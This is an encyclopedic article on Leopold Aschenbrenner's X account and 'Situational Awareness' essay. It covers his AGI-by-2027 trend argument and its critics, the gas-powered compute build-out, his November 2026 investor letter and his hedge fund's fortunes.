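# Leopold Aschenbrenner's X account on the AGI race and national security

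## The account and the launch of "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German-born AI researcher and investor who posts on X as @leopoldasch. In June 2024 he used the account to launch "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead", a 165-page series of essays. He argued that AI able to do an AI researcher's job could arrive by 2027, and that the data centres and power plants behind it would cost trillions of dollars. He also argued that the leading American labs were leaving their secrets open to Chinese theft, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Technology investors and national security officials soon began sharing the series.

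Goldman (2025) relates in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. He studied economics and mathematics-statistics. In 2022 he worked for the FTX Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, until the exchange collapsed that November. He joined OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023, which looked for ways to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but he disputes that account. Two months later he published the essay "Situational Awareness" and launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund lost most of its value in July 2026 and was investing again by early August.

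Aschenbrenner's X account is a personal one, and little of it can be read outside X. No dated follower count, figure for how often he posts, or posts from 2023, when he was doing alignment research, have turned up elsewhere. He and eleven others wrote the Superalignment team's December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization, which examined whether a weaker model can usefully supervise a stronger one. Whether he promoted the paper on X is unknown.

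In a podcast exchange reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters*, Aschenbrenner half-credited the economist Tyler Cowen with introducing him to the platform's AI and economics crowd, or "the Twitter weirdos". Cowen, who co-writes the Marginal Revolution blog, had given him a grant when he was 17 and had advised him against graduate school.

*The Leopold Model* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a long summary of the essay and reactions to it, reproduces one of Aschenbrenner's posts without its date. In that post, he wrote that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" and that accepting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". The first statement also appears in the essay's chapter summary, so the post at least partly advertised the essay. Other passages that Mowshowitz prints under Aschenbrenner's name come from the essay, and other users had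 quoted some of them on X, so they are easy to mistake for posts.

### The argument and its vocabulary

Aschenbrenner (2024) says at the front of *Situational Awareness* that he based the essay on publicly available information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", meaning talk in San Francisco. He adds that he used to work at OpenAI, and the list implies that he used nothing confidential from there.

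The argument begins with a count of orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold increase, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models grows by about half an OOM a year, and that algorithms improve at a similar rate, so the same result takes less computing power each year. He multiplies the two to get what he calls effective compute, which on these figures grows about tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold in four years. He also counts "unhobbling", his word for gains from removing a model's practical limits, for example by giving it tools or time to reason.

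Aschenbrenner's announcement of *Situational Awareness* on his blog has a paragraph on each chapter, and the whole chain is short enough to follow there:

- If the trends hold, the step from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, to the models of 2027 will be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He likens that earlier step to the one from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. It would plausibly bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.
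- Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The product would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human across intellectual work.
- The build-out of chips, data centres and electricity will absorb many trillions of dollars before 2030.
- Superintelligence would give whoever holds it a decisive military and economic advantage, and China can still get there by theft. It could take model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, since whoever copies them has the model. It could also take algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a lab train better models with the same computing power.
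- Nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people. He thinks the problem is solvable, and that a rapid intelligence explosion is a dangerous time to be solving it.
- The American government will therefore step in by 2027 or 2028 with an AGI effort of its own, which he calls The Project. He both expects this and favours it.

His definition of AGI is narrower than some. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, describes AGI as technology that can generally automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. For Aschenbrenner's second step, a system that could do AI research but was poor at law or accounting would be enough to start the feedback he describes. He also describes AGI more loosely as a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company as a remote colleague would, takes on a project and comes back with a draft.

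Mowshowitz, who showed Aschenbrenner a draft of his summary, judged that nearly all of the argument in "Situational Awareness" depends on its forecast of AI capabilities. If AI does not soon start speeding up its own development, there is no case for a trillion-dollar cluster or for The Project. He made an exception for the advice on lab security, because he thought the labs' defences were inadequate even against ordinary threats. He also found that the essay often fails to separate Aschenbrenner's predictions from his recommendations, which matters for the dispute about the launch.

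### The launch on X

Kannegieter dates the essay's release to 4 June 2024. The copy now in circulation is a revision of 6 June. Aschenbrenner published the essay as a website and a PDF, and announced it in a thread on X. The evidence for the thread is a link on Marginal Revolution, which listed a "Twitter short TOC preview" (a short table of contents) alongside the PDF and the web version. The thread's wording, length and view count are not available outside X.

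The closest readable text to the thread is the announcement on Aschenbrenner's blog. It opens with "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI" and continues with the chapter paragraphs summarised above. A thread that served as a table of contents may well have used the same paragraphs, since he reused them elsewhere. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the notice for a talk he gave that September, has an abstract whose opening matches them word for word. The thread's wording is still a guess, so the blog text should not be quoted as a post.

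The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview of about four and a half hours, alongside the essay. Near the start, he told listeners that the series was appearing that day, and a podcast directory's entry for *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) also gives 4 June. They recorded the interview about eleven days earlier, since Aschenbrenner remarks that Nvidia's first blockbuster earnings call took place "exactly a year ago today", and that call was on 24 May 2023.

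Patel introduced Aschenbrenner as a friend and mentioned that he was starting an investment firm with money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The essay, the interview and the fund became public together. Listeners could tell from the first minute of the podcast that Aschenbrenner stood to gain if investors came to share his view of AI.

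### Who passed it on

Several of the early endorsements came from people who knew him. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked with him at OpenAI, called the essay "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". Aaronson introduced Aschenbrenner as a friend in *Situational Awareness*, a post on his blog. Cowen's blog supplied the links.

The response on X was mixed. Mowshowitz collected dozens of reactions, many of them posts and most undated. Will Bryk, who runs a search start-up, compared reading the essay to getting an early look at Leo Szilard's 1939 letter on the atomic bomb. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder wrote that she was rethinking her life plans. Tamay Besiroglu, who had spent much of the previous year studying the trends Aschenbrenner extrapolates, found the case well argued but put somewhat lower odds on 2027. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on software and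 finance, highlighted Aschenbrenner's warning that no crack team is coming to handle AGI. The software engineer Grady Booch, by contrast, said the essay was wrong in so many ways that he did not know where to begin. Others accepted much of the forecast but rejected the idea of racing China.

Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, was the best-known person to share the essay, but she did so months after its launch. Goldman mentions that she praised it on social media, and her name often comes up in accounts of how it went viral. According to *Panda vs. Eagle*, a newsletter post critical of the essay's policy advice, she reshared it "on Wednesday". The post is undated, but it treats OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, as new, and a meeting that November as still to come. Her endorsement therefore came in the autumn, when the essay already had a following in AI policy circles, and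 cannot explain its success in June.

Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), drew ten takeaways from the essay for a general audience. It cautioned that Aschenbrenner, as an AI investor, was "not a disinterested party", and that most experts at the time did not expect the existing kind of language model to lead to AGI.

Goldman asked more than a dozen people around Aschenbrenner why this essay spread when similar ones had not. An AI governance specialist told her that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading labs and that he had packaged them well. A former OpenAI researcher credited his sense of timing and of what powerful people wanted to hear, "even if the details were wrong". Some AI safety researchers thought he had sold out by turning arguments for caution into a pitch to investors.

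### The charge of coordinated promotion

People in the AI safety community also objected to the manner of the launch. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, accepted many of Aschenbrenner's empirical claims and his timelines, and was already planning around them, but objected to how the essay tried to persuade. The commenter said the essay flattered readers with a glimpse of a small circle of the smartest people, who had bought shares in the chip maker TSMC before anyone else. It also hinted that readers who believed it could still get rich, described a geopolitical outcome as inevitable, and made The Project sound like the most exclusive job in the world. The commenter thought it clear that people had arranged the many approving retweets on launch day behind the scenes. To the commenter, all this looked like an attempt to make a story come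 true by spreading it, and the same community would have censured such a piece a decade earlier.

Another commenter rejected this framing, arguing that the list, except perhaps for its last item, consisted of empirical claims. There was nothing wrong with making such claims if they were true, the commenter said, and anyone who thought them false should say so and explain why. The first commenter responded with an imagined conversation in which someone asks a financial firm about its accounts and is told only how clever its engineers are and how rich its recruits will become. Those answers might all be true and still leave the question about the accounts unanswered.

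The commenter offered no evidence of coordination beyond the pattern of retweets, which nobody outside X can check without the posts and their times. Preparation for the launch is documented. In the front matter, Aschenbrenner thanks many friends for comments on earlier drafts and names Patel among the people whose conversations had shaped his thinking. Patel had the interview ready days ahead. Some of Aschenbrenner's friends could therefore have praised the essay within hours of its release because they had already read it. On launch day, this would have looked the same as an organised campaign, and both could have happened.

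Few people on either side doubt that Aschenbrenner wanted readers to act, but James Payor, in a post that Mowshowitz collected, expressed distrust of his stated intentions. Mowshowitz disagreed. He believed that Aschenbrenner expected the future he described, but granted that the text was also rhetoric, written to move national security readers and excite investors. Goldman likewise describes the essay as an attempt at a new "Long Telegram", the 1946 cable in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert Washington to the Soviet threat.

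The reply answers the charge of coordination better than the worry about self-fulfilling prophecy. A critic whose response to *Situational Awareness* appeared on Twitter and then on the Effective Altruism Forum expressed that worry as "Maps pull the territory". Some of Aschenbrenner's claims, such as how well a lab guards its model weights, are true or false whatever his readers think, but his readers could help bring about the race with China and the government project he forecasts, because the officials he hoped to reach are among those who would start the project. If they did so after reading him, the prediction would come true, but it would still be unclear whether the race had been inevitable.

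## AGI by 2027 and the "straight lines" argument

Aschenbrenner posted that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and his one-line justification was belief in "straight lines on a graph". The essay's first chapter is devoted to the forecast behind the post. Mowshowitz reprinted the post with a series of replies. The people who replied disputed the inference from those lines to AGI, but few disputed that the lines had been straight so far.

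### How the graph works

The horizontal axis shows time. The left axis shows effective compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a tenfold increase, so anything that grows by the same factor each year appears as a straight line. Aschenbrenner added a second scale on the right that equates GPT-2 with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary schooler and GPT-4 with a smart high-schooler, with an automated AI researcher or engineer further up.

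The slope comes from two trends of about half an OOM a year each. For computing power, he used a decade and a half of data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. For algorithms, the best data come from ImageNet, an image-recognition test. The computing power needed for a given score fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, but with wider error bars, partly because the leading labs had stopped publishing their efficiency gains.

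Aschenbrenner's estimates, in OOMs, are these:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The two trends alone would give four OOMs in four years. His best guess is about five, so he is assuming faster growth than the trends show. Since his best guess for algorithms is two, the other three have to come from computing power. He considers two OOMs of computing power very likely and three only plausible, because three would take a cluster costing $100 billion or more.

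He left unhobbling off the graph because he found it hard to put on the same scale, but his evidence for its effect is substantial. Getting a model to work through a mathematics problem step by step could help more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tested versions of GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks. The base model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released 20%, and later versions with better training and tools nearly 40%.

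He thought models could gain a great deal from thinking for longer. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens, four OOMs more, would correspond to months of work. Jones (2021) had found with the board game Hex that 1.2 OOMs more computing power during play could replace one OOM of training. If language models behaved the same way, four OOMs of extra thinking would be worth about three of training, or very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

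The "drop-in remote worker" depends on gains of this kind. Someone who accepted only the straight lines could expect a much smarter chatbot by 2027, and Aschenbrenner lists "merely expert chatbots" among the ways his forecast could fail.

### The labels on the right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, agreed that AGI by 2027 was plausible, but only "because we are too ignorant to rule it out". He wrote that nobody knows how far up the graph's left-hand axis human-level research lies. He said he objected only to the labels on the right, not to the straightness of the line.

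For example, if effective compute keeps growing by one OOM a year from 2023, an automated AI researcher that needs five OOMs more than GPT-4 would arrive in 2028, and one that needs eight would arrive in 2031. The graph contains no measurement that would tell these cases apart.

Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023, expected future models to continue the trend, but he thought the right-hand scale made the argument circular. He distinguished crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to deal with new things. In his view, all the GPT models had far more crystallised intelligence than a high-schooler and far less fluid intelligence than a preschooler. If so, the models had never been progressing from preschooler to high-schooler, and another jump of the same size would not necessarily produce a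 researcher.

Kerry Vaughan-Rowe objected that GPT-4 was much better than a high-schooler at some tasks and extremely bad at others, including reasoning and planning, and that this was why attempts to build AI agents on it had achieved nothing. Vaughan-Rowe could respect many views on whether more computing power would fix this, but had trouble respecting the view that a line on a graph made the answer obvious. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, noted that the essay does not define intelligence and doubted that averaging such uneven abilities was rigorous. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought the argument was invalid, though he did not disagree with its conclusion.

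Aschenbrenner answered that he had dealt with this in the essay, and to some extent he had. He calls comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and grants that GPT-4 is uneven. He argues that the raw intelligence is mostly there and that most of the failures come from obvious handicaps that unhobbling will remove. This does answer Vaughan-Rowe, and events have largely supported it. OpenAI's o1, released three months after the essay, reasoned at length before it answered. In his two-year review, *Situational Awareness Two Years On* (2026), Philipp Dubach counts the growth of such "test-time compute" as one of eight confirmed technology predictions.

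He has less of an answer to Yudkowsky. He cites evidence that performance on coding problems improves predictably across six orders of magnitude of compute. This supports extrapolating scores on an existing test, but it does not show at what point a model can do an AI researcher's job. For that he relies on the size of the previous jump, measured on the school scale that he has just called flawed. If the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was like going from preschooler to high-schooler, he argues, another jump of that size should reach the level of a PhD or beyond.

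Mowshowitz gave 85% odds that the trends on the left-hand axis would stay straight for a while longer, and about 50% odds that they would produce capabilities roughly as Aschenbrenner expected. He thought the post greatly oversimplified the matter, though he did not think Aschenbrenner was unaware of the complications. Aschenbrenner warns in the essay that "the error bars are large", but the post, as Mowshowitz reprinted it, has no such warning.

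### Davidad's recalculation

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as Davidad, accepted the method but redid the calculation using Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Together these give 12.3-fold growth a year, or 1.09 orders of magnitude, so five orders of magnitude take about 4.6 years. Davidad's own answer was the second quarter of 2028 rather than the last quarter of 2027, and he jokingly presented the gap as significant.

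The projected date depends as much on the starting point as on the rate. A period of 4.6 years ends in autumn 2027, within Aschenbrenner's deadline, if it starts with GPT-4's release in March 2023, but in summer 2028 if it starts at the end of 2023. Davidad's date falls between the two, so he may have counted from partway through 2023 or required slightly more than five OOMs.

Davidad's more serious complaint was that growth had been slowing as language models came to dominate large-scale AI work, and Aschenbrenner's dashed projection ignored the slowdown or even reversed it. The arithmetic supports this, because five OOMs in four years is 1.25 a year, faster than the trend on either set of figures. Davidad still agreed that late 2027 was plausible, but his single most likely date was the third quarter of 2029, and his median was the second quarter of 2031.

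### Obstacles that computing power might not remove

In August 2024, Kannegieter doubted that scale would be enough. He argued that language models match patterns and do not reason, citing the ARC puzzles, abstract tests on which the best model then scored 43% and people averaged 84%. He also expected trouble from hallucinations, the false but convincing statements that models produce, because a research agent that built new work on even a few of them would soon be useless. He counted only one use of the word "hallucination" in the essay's 165 pages.

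His third obstacle was data. Analysts he cited expected high-quality public text to run out around 2028, and much of what experts know has never been written down. Aschenbrenner reported that Meta's Llama 3 had trained on over 15 trillion tokens, while a standard archive of the web held only about 30 trillion after a simple removal of duplicates. He saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall, but guessed that the labs would find a way around the problem. His example was AlphaGo, which first imitated human games of Go and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. Kannegieter replied that every game of Go has a clear winner, while most real tasks have no such reward to learn from.

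Kannegieter's benchmark evidence is now out of date. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, using a very large amount of computing power, scored 87.5% on the ARC puzzles, above the human average he had cited. His point about AlphaGo has held up better, because a program can check a piece of code or the answer to an exam question, but it is much harder to check whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

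### The letter of November 2026

Aschenbrenner renewed the forecast on 24 November 2026 in a 167-page letter to the fund's investors, which other people then spread. Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* that a stock analyst had put the full text online, and Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Is Now Building Itself* that a summary went viral on X. No post by Aschenbrenner about the letter has surfaced outside X.

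The new argument is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Xiaojing (2026), in the Tencent News article *The Wiped-Out "AI Stock God" Wrote a 167-Page Letter*, lists some of the letter's evidence. OpenAI's research organisation now gets about eight days of work from AI agents for every day a person works, up from 0.7 in May 2025. Anthropic's engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. Aschenbrenner concludes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He expects 2027 to bring two to six years of progress at the 2024 rate, with a median of about three.

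The present-day figures are consistent with each other. At the old pace, hardware and algorithms each contributed half an OOM a year. Doubling or tripling the contribution from algorithms makes it 1 to 1.5 OOMs, or 1.5 to 2 with hardware included. Making three years of progress in one year would take three OOMs. If hardware still contributed half an OOM, algorithms would have to contribute 2.5, five times their old pace. For the median forecast to hold, algorithmic progress would therefore have to roughly double in speed again, averaged over all of 2027. Six years of progress in one would require algorithms to improve at eleven times their old pace.

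The letter also includes a timetable, which Ifeng (2026) reports in *"AI Stock God's" 167-Page Investment Letter Sets Off Silicon Valley*. Under this timetable, Anthropic's model Claude will fully automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. Superhuman automated researchers will appear at the end of that year, and full superintelligence will follow in 2028. In a note, Aschenbrenner admits that he assumed the curve behind the June and November dates and did not fit it to data. His 2024 trend lines were at least based on years of measurements.

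According to Xiaojing, he also concedes that researchers can produce 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips and some of the work needs human judgement. He thinks this bottleneck will slow the acceleration without stopping it. He expects that from 2028 AI will help design chips, and robots will help build data centres, which would also loosen the limits on hardware.

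Elon Musk commented twice on X, according to Ifeng. He first joked that the fund lacked situational awareness and should rename itself accordingly, a jab at its recent losses. A few hours later he wrote that Aschenbrenner was right to expect superintelligence and robots to far surpass everything humans do, but that the timing of investments was extremely important on such a violent exponential curve. He did not endorse 2027 or 2028 in either post.

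The business site FourWeekMBA pointed out that Aschenbrenner's letter credited Anthropic with more than $200 billion in cash, when the company's filing showed $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Leaked Letter Foresees a Giant AI Leap in 2027*, also found claims that did not match official data and urged caution because of Aschenbrenner's financial interest. Another analyst found the reasoning inconsistent, because if AI is about to make Nvidia's engineers and designs worthless, it should also help competitors catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

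### Evidence on AI-accelerated research

In May 2026 the evidence from inside Anthropic was still thin. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that its survey on the use of its models provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

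That has since happened. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Aschenbrenner cites the assessment in his letter, giving the figures as 1.9 times and about 80%.

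METR's estimate is good evidence for his view of the present pace, but weaker evidence for AGI by 2027 because it covers one company and only well-specified tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it.

METR's finding also doesn't show how much of the invention AI does. A lab could double its pace by handing well-specified work to agents while people supply most of the ideas. As agents take over more of that work, further progress depends more on the ideas, so the letter's step from 50% to 95% automation in five months looks especially doubtful.

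Still, forecasters have underestimated AI progress before, which is a reason to take early dates seriously. Aschenbrenner's example is MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted the best model's score on it for June 2022. The best model got about 50% right, far above the top of their range, and the median machine-learning researcher had expected a lower score than the forecasters had. He picked an example that suits his case, but a miss of that size within ten months is a reason for caution about the survey of AI researchers that Kannegieter cited in 2024. Its respondents gave even odds of automating work such as AI research only by 2060.

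Curves that bend upwards also need careful interpretation. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. Much of this apparent acceleration came from Anthropic making up a growing share of the total, because its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold.

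Ege Erdil expected a longer wait, although he and Besiroglu wrote the ImageNet study that Aschenbrenner used for his algorithmic trend. In Patel's interview with them, published in April 2025, Erdil predicted that AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does by around 2045. He doubted that AI could speed up its own development very far without much more computing power for experiments, the bottleneck Aschenbrenner concedes in his letter. However, doing every remote job is a higher bar than Aschenbrenner's AGI, and Erdil spoke well before METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic.

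### What the 2027 date still requires

Much of what Aschenbrenner expected on the way to AGI has happened. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article in which Stephen Witt counts AI outperforming people with PhDs at intellectual tasks among the predictions that have come true. Dubach also counts the saturation of GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, among them. When the essay appeared, the model Aschenbrenner cited as the leader scored about 60% on GPQA and specialists scored about 80%. He expected models to saturate the test within a generation or two.

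The 2027 claim, however, was about a whole job, not a test score. By Aschenbrenner's own timetable, Anthropic will have automated only half of its research and development by June 2027, with the engineering further along than the research. To meet the date, models would have to come up with new methods as good as people's and choose experiments well, since chips limit how many anyone can run. The essay's forecast runs to the end of 2027, the same date the letter gives for the superhuman automated researcher, so Aschenbrenner has not moved the date in two and a half years.

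## The compute build-out and the author's financial stake

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 depends on labs training their models on ever larger clusters of linked chips. He extrapolates the growth of these clusters in the essay chapter "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster". The fund he launched alongside the essay then invested in companies that supply the chips and power.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

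Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and extends the trend to 2030, increasing the number of chips tenfold every two years. He counts chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when he wrote, and describes the results as rough estimates.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
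| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

Every row works out to about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so chips that do more work per watt would lower the power figures. Aschenbrenner thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster would be for superintelligence, or for AGI if it is harder than he expects.

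Companies also need chips to run finished models for their customers. Aschenbrenner guesses that total world investment in AI will roughly double each year, from $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. He expects it to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, which would be about 3% of American GDP. Annual spending on the Manhattan Project and on the Apollo programme peaked at 0.4% of GDP. His closest precedent is British railway building, where investment from 1841 to 1850 totalled about 40% of one year's GDP.

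His essay links to other people's X posts as sources for a rumour about a gigawatt cluster in Kuwait and an estimate of Microsoft's AI revenue.

### Why electricity, and why gas

Aschenbrenner wrote that power was probably the biggest constraint on supply. He said companies were willing to pay for a 10 GW cluster but did not know where to find that much power. American electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, long-term contracts tied up most existing power, and a large nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. He worried less about chips, because AI used under a tenth of TSMC's most advanced production and could take a larger share, but he expected shortages of memory and of advanced packaging, the process that joins chips to their memory.

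His remedy is American natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale, around Pennsylvania, was producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day. He estimates this could generate almost 150 GW in simple generators, or 250 GW in combined-cycle plants, which also use their exhaust heat. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, each producing around 10 million cubic feet a day. Forty rigs, each drilling three wells a month, could finish them in ten months.

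His own figures suggest that he needs more wells than that. Twelve hundred wells would produce 12 billion cubic feet a day, enough for about 83 GW in combined-cycle plants or 50 GW in simple generators. Reaching 100 GW would take 1,440 to 2,400 wells, or 12 to 20 months of drilling. He adds in a footnote that two new wells a month, drilled by one rig, could then keep production steady. But a well yields about 20 billion cubic feet over its lifetime, so producing 12 billion a day would deplete the equivalent of 18 wells a month, and replacing them would take six rigs. His conclusion still holds after both corrections, since the Marcellus had about 40 rigs operating in 2024 and 80 as recently as 2019.

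Aschenbrenner thought building enough turbines would be the harder part. He estimated that 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion and that a combined-cycle plant would take about two years to build.

He called the remaining barriers "entirely self-made", meaning slow permits and the climate commitments of the government and large technology companies. If the country rejected gas, he wanted deregulation to speed up solar power, batteries, small reactors and geothermal energy. He feared that companies would otherwise build in the Gulf states, which he considered a security risk.

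### Sites, power plants and turbines

Gas has become the main answer to the power shortage, as Aschenbrenner recommended. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects it to provide most of the net new American power in the short term, according to *Gas-Fired Intelligence*, an article from the venture capital firm a16z. Fortune (2025) reported that Homer City, a former coal plant in Pennsylvania, was being converted to burn gas and would provide up to 4.5 GW for a data-centre campus. EQT, the largest gas producer in the Marcellus shale, had agreed to supply the gas.

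*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Philipp Dubach's audit of the essay, lists larger projects. Meta has ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion, a 7.5 GW development in Louisiana. Microsoft, the oil company Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 are planning 5 GW in West Texas. Across the United States, more than 250 GW of new gas capacity was in development.

These plans are roughly the size that Aschenbrenner's table gives for 2028, though the largest is below 10 GW. The figures are totals for whole sites, which companies will build in stages and use for more than training. The developers of Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to have 200 MW of an eventual 5 GW running by the third quarter of 2026. A planned 7.5 GW site is therefore little evidence of whether anyone was operating a 1 GW training cluster in 2026, the size the table gives for that year. A single 100 GW cluster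 by 2030 would need about 13 times Hyperion's planned power.

The spending is also on roughly the scale he expected. The American Stargate plan, which involves OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, calls for $500 billion over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, a quarter of what he forecast for the whole world in 2026, though the money has been announced rather than spent.

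Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about turbines. Dubach reports that lead times for the largest ones have reached six years and that manufacturers have sold their output through 2027. With a six-year wait, a turbine ordered in 2026 would arrive in 2032, after the date Aschenbrenner gives for the trillion-dollar cluster. He was right that turbines would be harder to get than gas, but a company can't finish a plant in two years if the turbines take longer than that to arrive. Supply may improve, since The Information reports that manufacturers' backlogs are allowing them to expand their factories. It also reports that gas producers, utilities and equipment makers have become powerful supporters of the build-out, which gives AI companies political allies outside technology.

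### Dubach's audit

Dubach judged the essay against evidence available by 21 May 2026. He chose the predictions without stating a rule, and gave verbal verdicts, such as "landed" or "tracking", instead of a score. He found that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions had come true or were on course. Besides the predictions about power and gas, he credited Aschenbrenner with seeing early that the Gulf states would bid for AI data centres.

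Most of the political programme had made no progress or moved backwards. The labs had not merged into a national project, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and Washington had loosened its controls on chip exports. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or the end of the decade.

Dubach traces the difference to Aschenbrenner's method. Aschenbrenner tells what he calls "the modal story", the course of events he thinks most likely, with dates, rather than assigning probabilities to several outcomes. Dubach argues that this works for quantities that follow steady trends, such as capital spending and power use, but works badly for elections, changes of leadership and alliances, where one decision can reverse the direction.

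This explanation is plausible, but the two groups of predictions also had different starting points. By June 2024 companies were already buying chips and looking for power, so the infrastructure forecasts only required them to do more of both, while the political forecasts required governments to start something new. Dubach grants that anyone who followed specialist chip research and the investor presentations of AMD, a rival of Nvidia, could have made most of the technology predictions. He thinks Aschenbrenner's contribution was to combine them into a single account with dates.

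One of Dubach's verdicts is too generous. The essay cites AMD's forecast of a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027, and Dubach credits Aschenbrenner because AMD later repeated the figure and forecast $1 trillion by 2030. But AMD sells those chips, and its higher forecast is not evidence of actual sales.

### The revenue forecast

Investment on this scale needs customers, and Aschenbrenner chose as his milestone the point when one big technology company, such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, would earn $100 billion a year from AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between August 2023 and February 2024. He extended that pace to $10 billion in early 2025 and $100 billion in mid-2026, and called the extrapolation very naive. Strict doubling every six months from February 2024 would reach $100 billion later, in December 2026.

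To make the figure believable, he suggested that a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers might pay $100 a month for an AI add-on. That would bring in $140 billion a year.

Google had not reached the milestone by May 2026, according to Dubach, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached it by July. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put their combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by then. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected it to reach $90 billion by the end of the year. Aschenbrenner was therefore about right on how fast demand would grow but wrong about which companies would benefit most.

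Xiaojing reports that in the November letter Aschenbrenner forecasts more than $1 trillion for the leading labs combined by the end of 2027. Reaching that from Todd's July 2026 figure would mean doubling about every five months, slightly faster than the pace he called naive in 2024.

### The fund's rise and collapse

In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner described the order in which he expected AI investments to pay off. Nvidia came first, followed by TSMC, packaging and memory, then power companies and natural gas, and later Google. A bet on real (after-inflation) interest rates rising above 10% came towards the end. Dubach found that the chip and power bets had done well by May 2026, while real ten-year rates were still between 2.0% and 2.4%.

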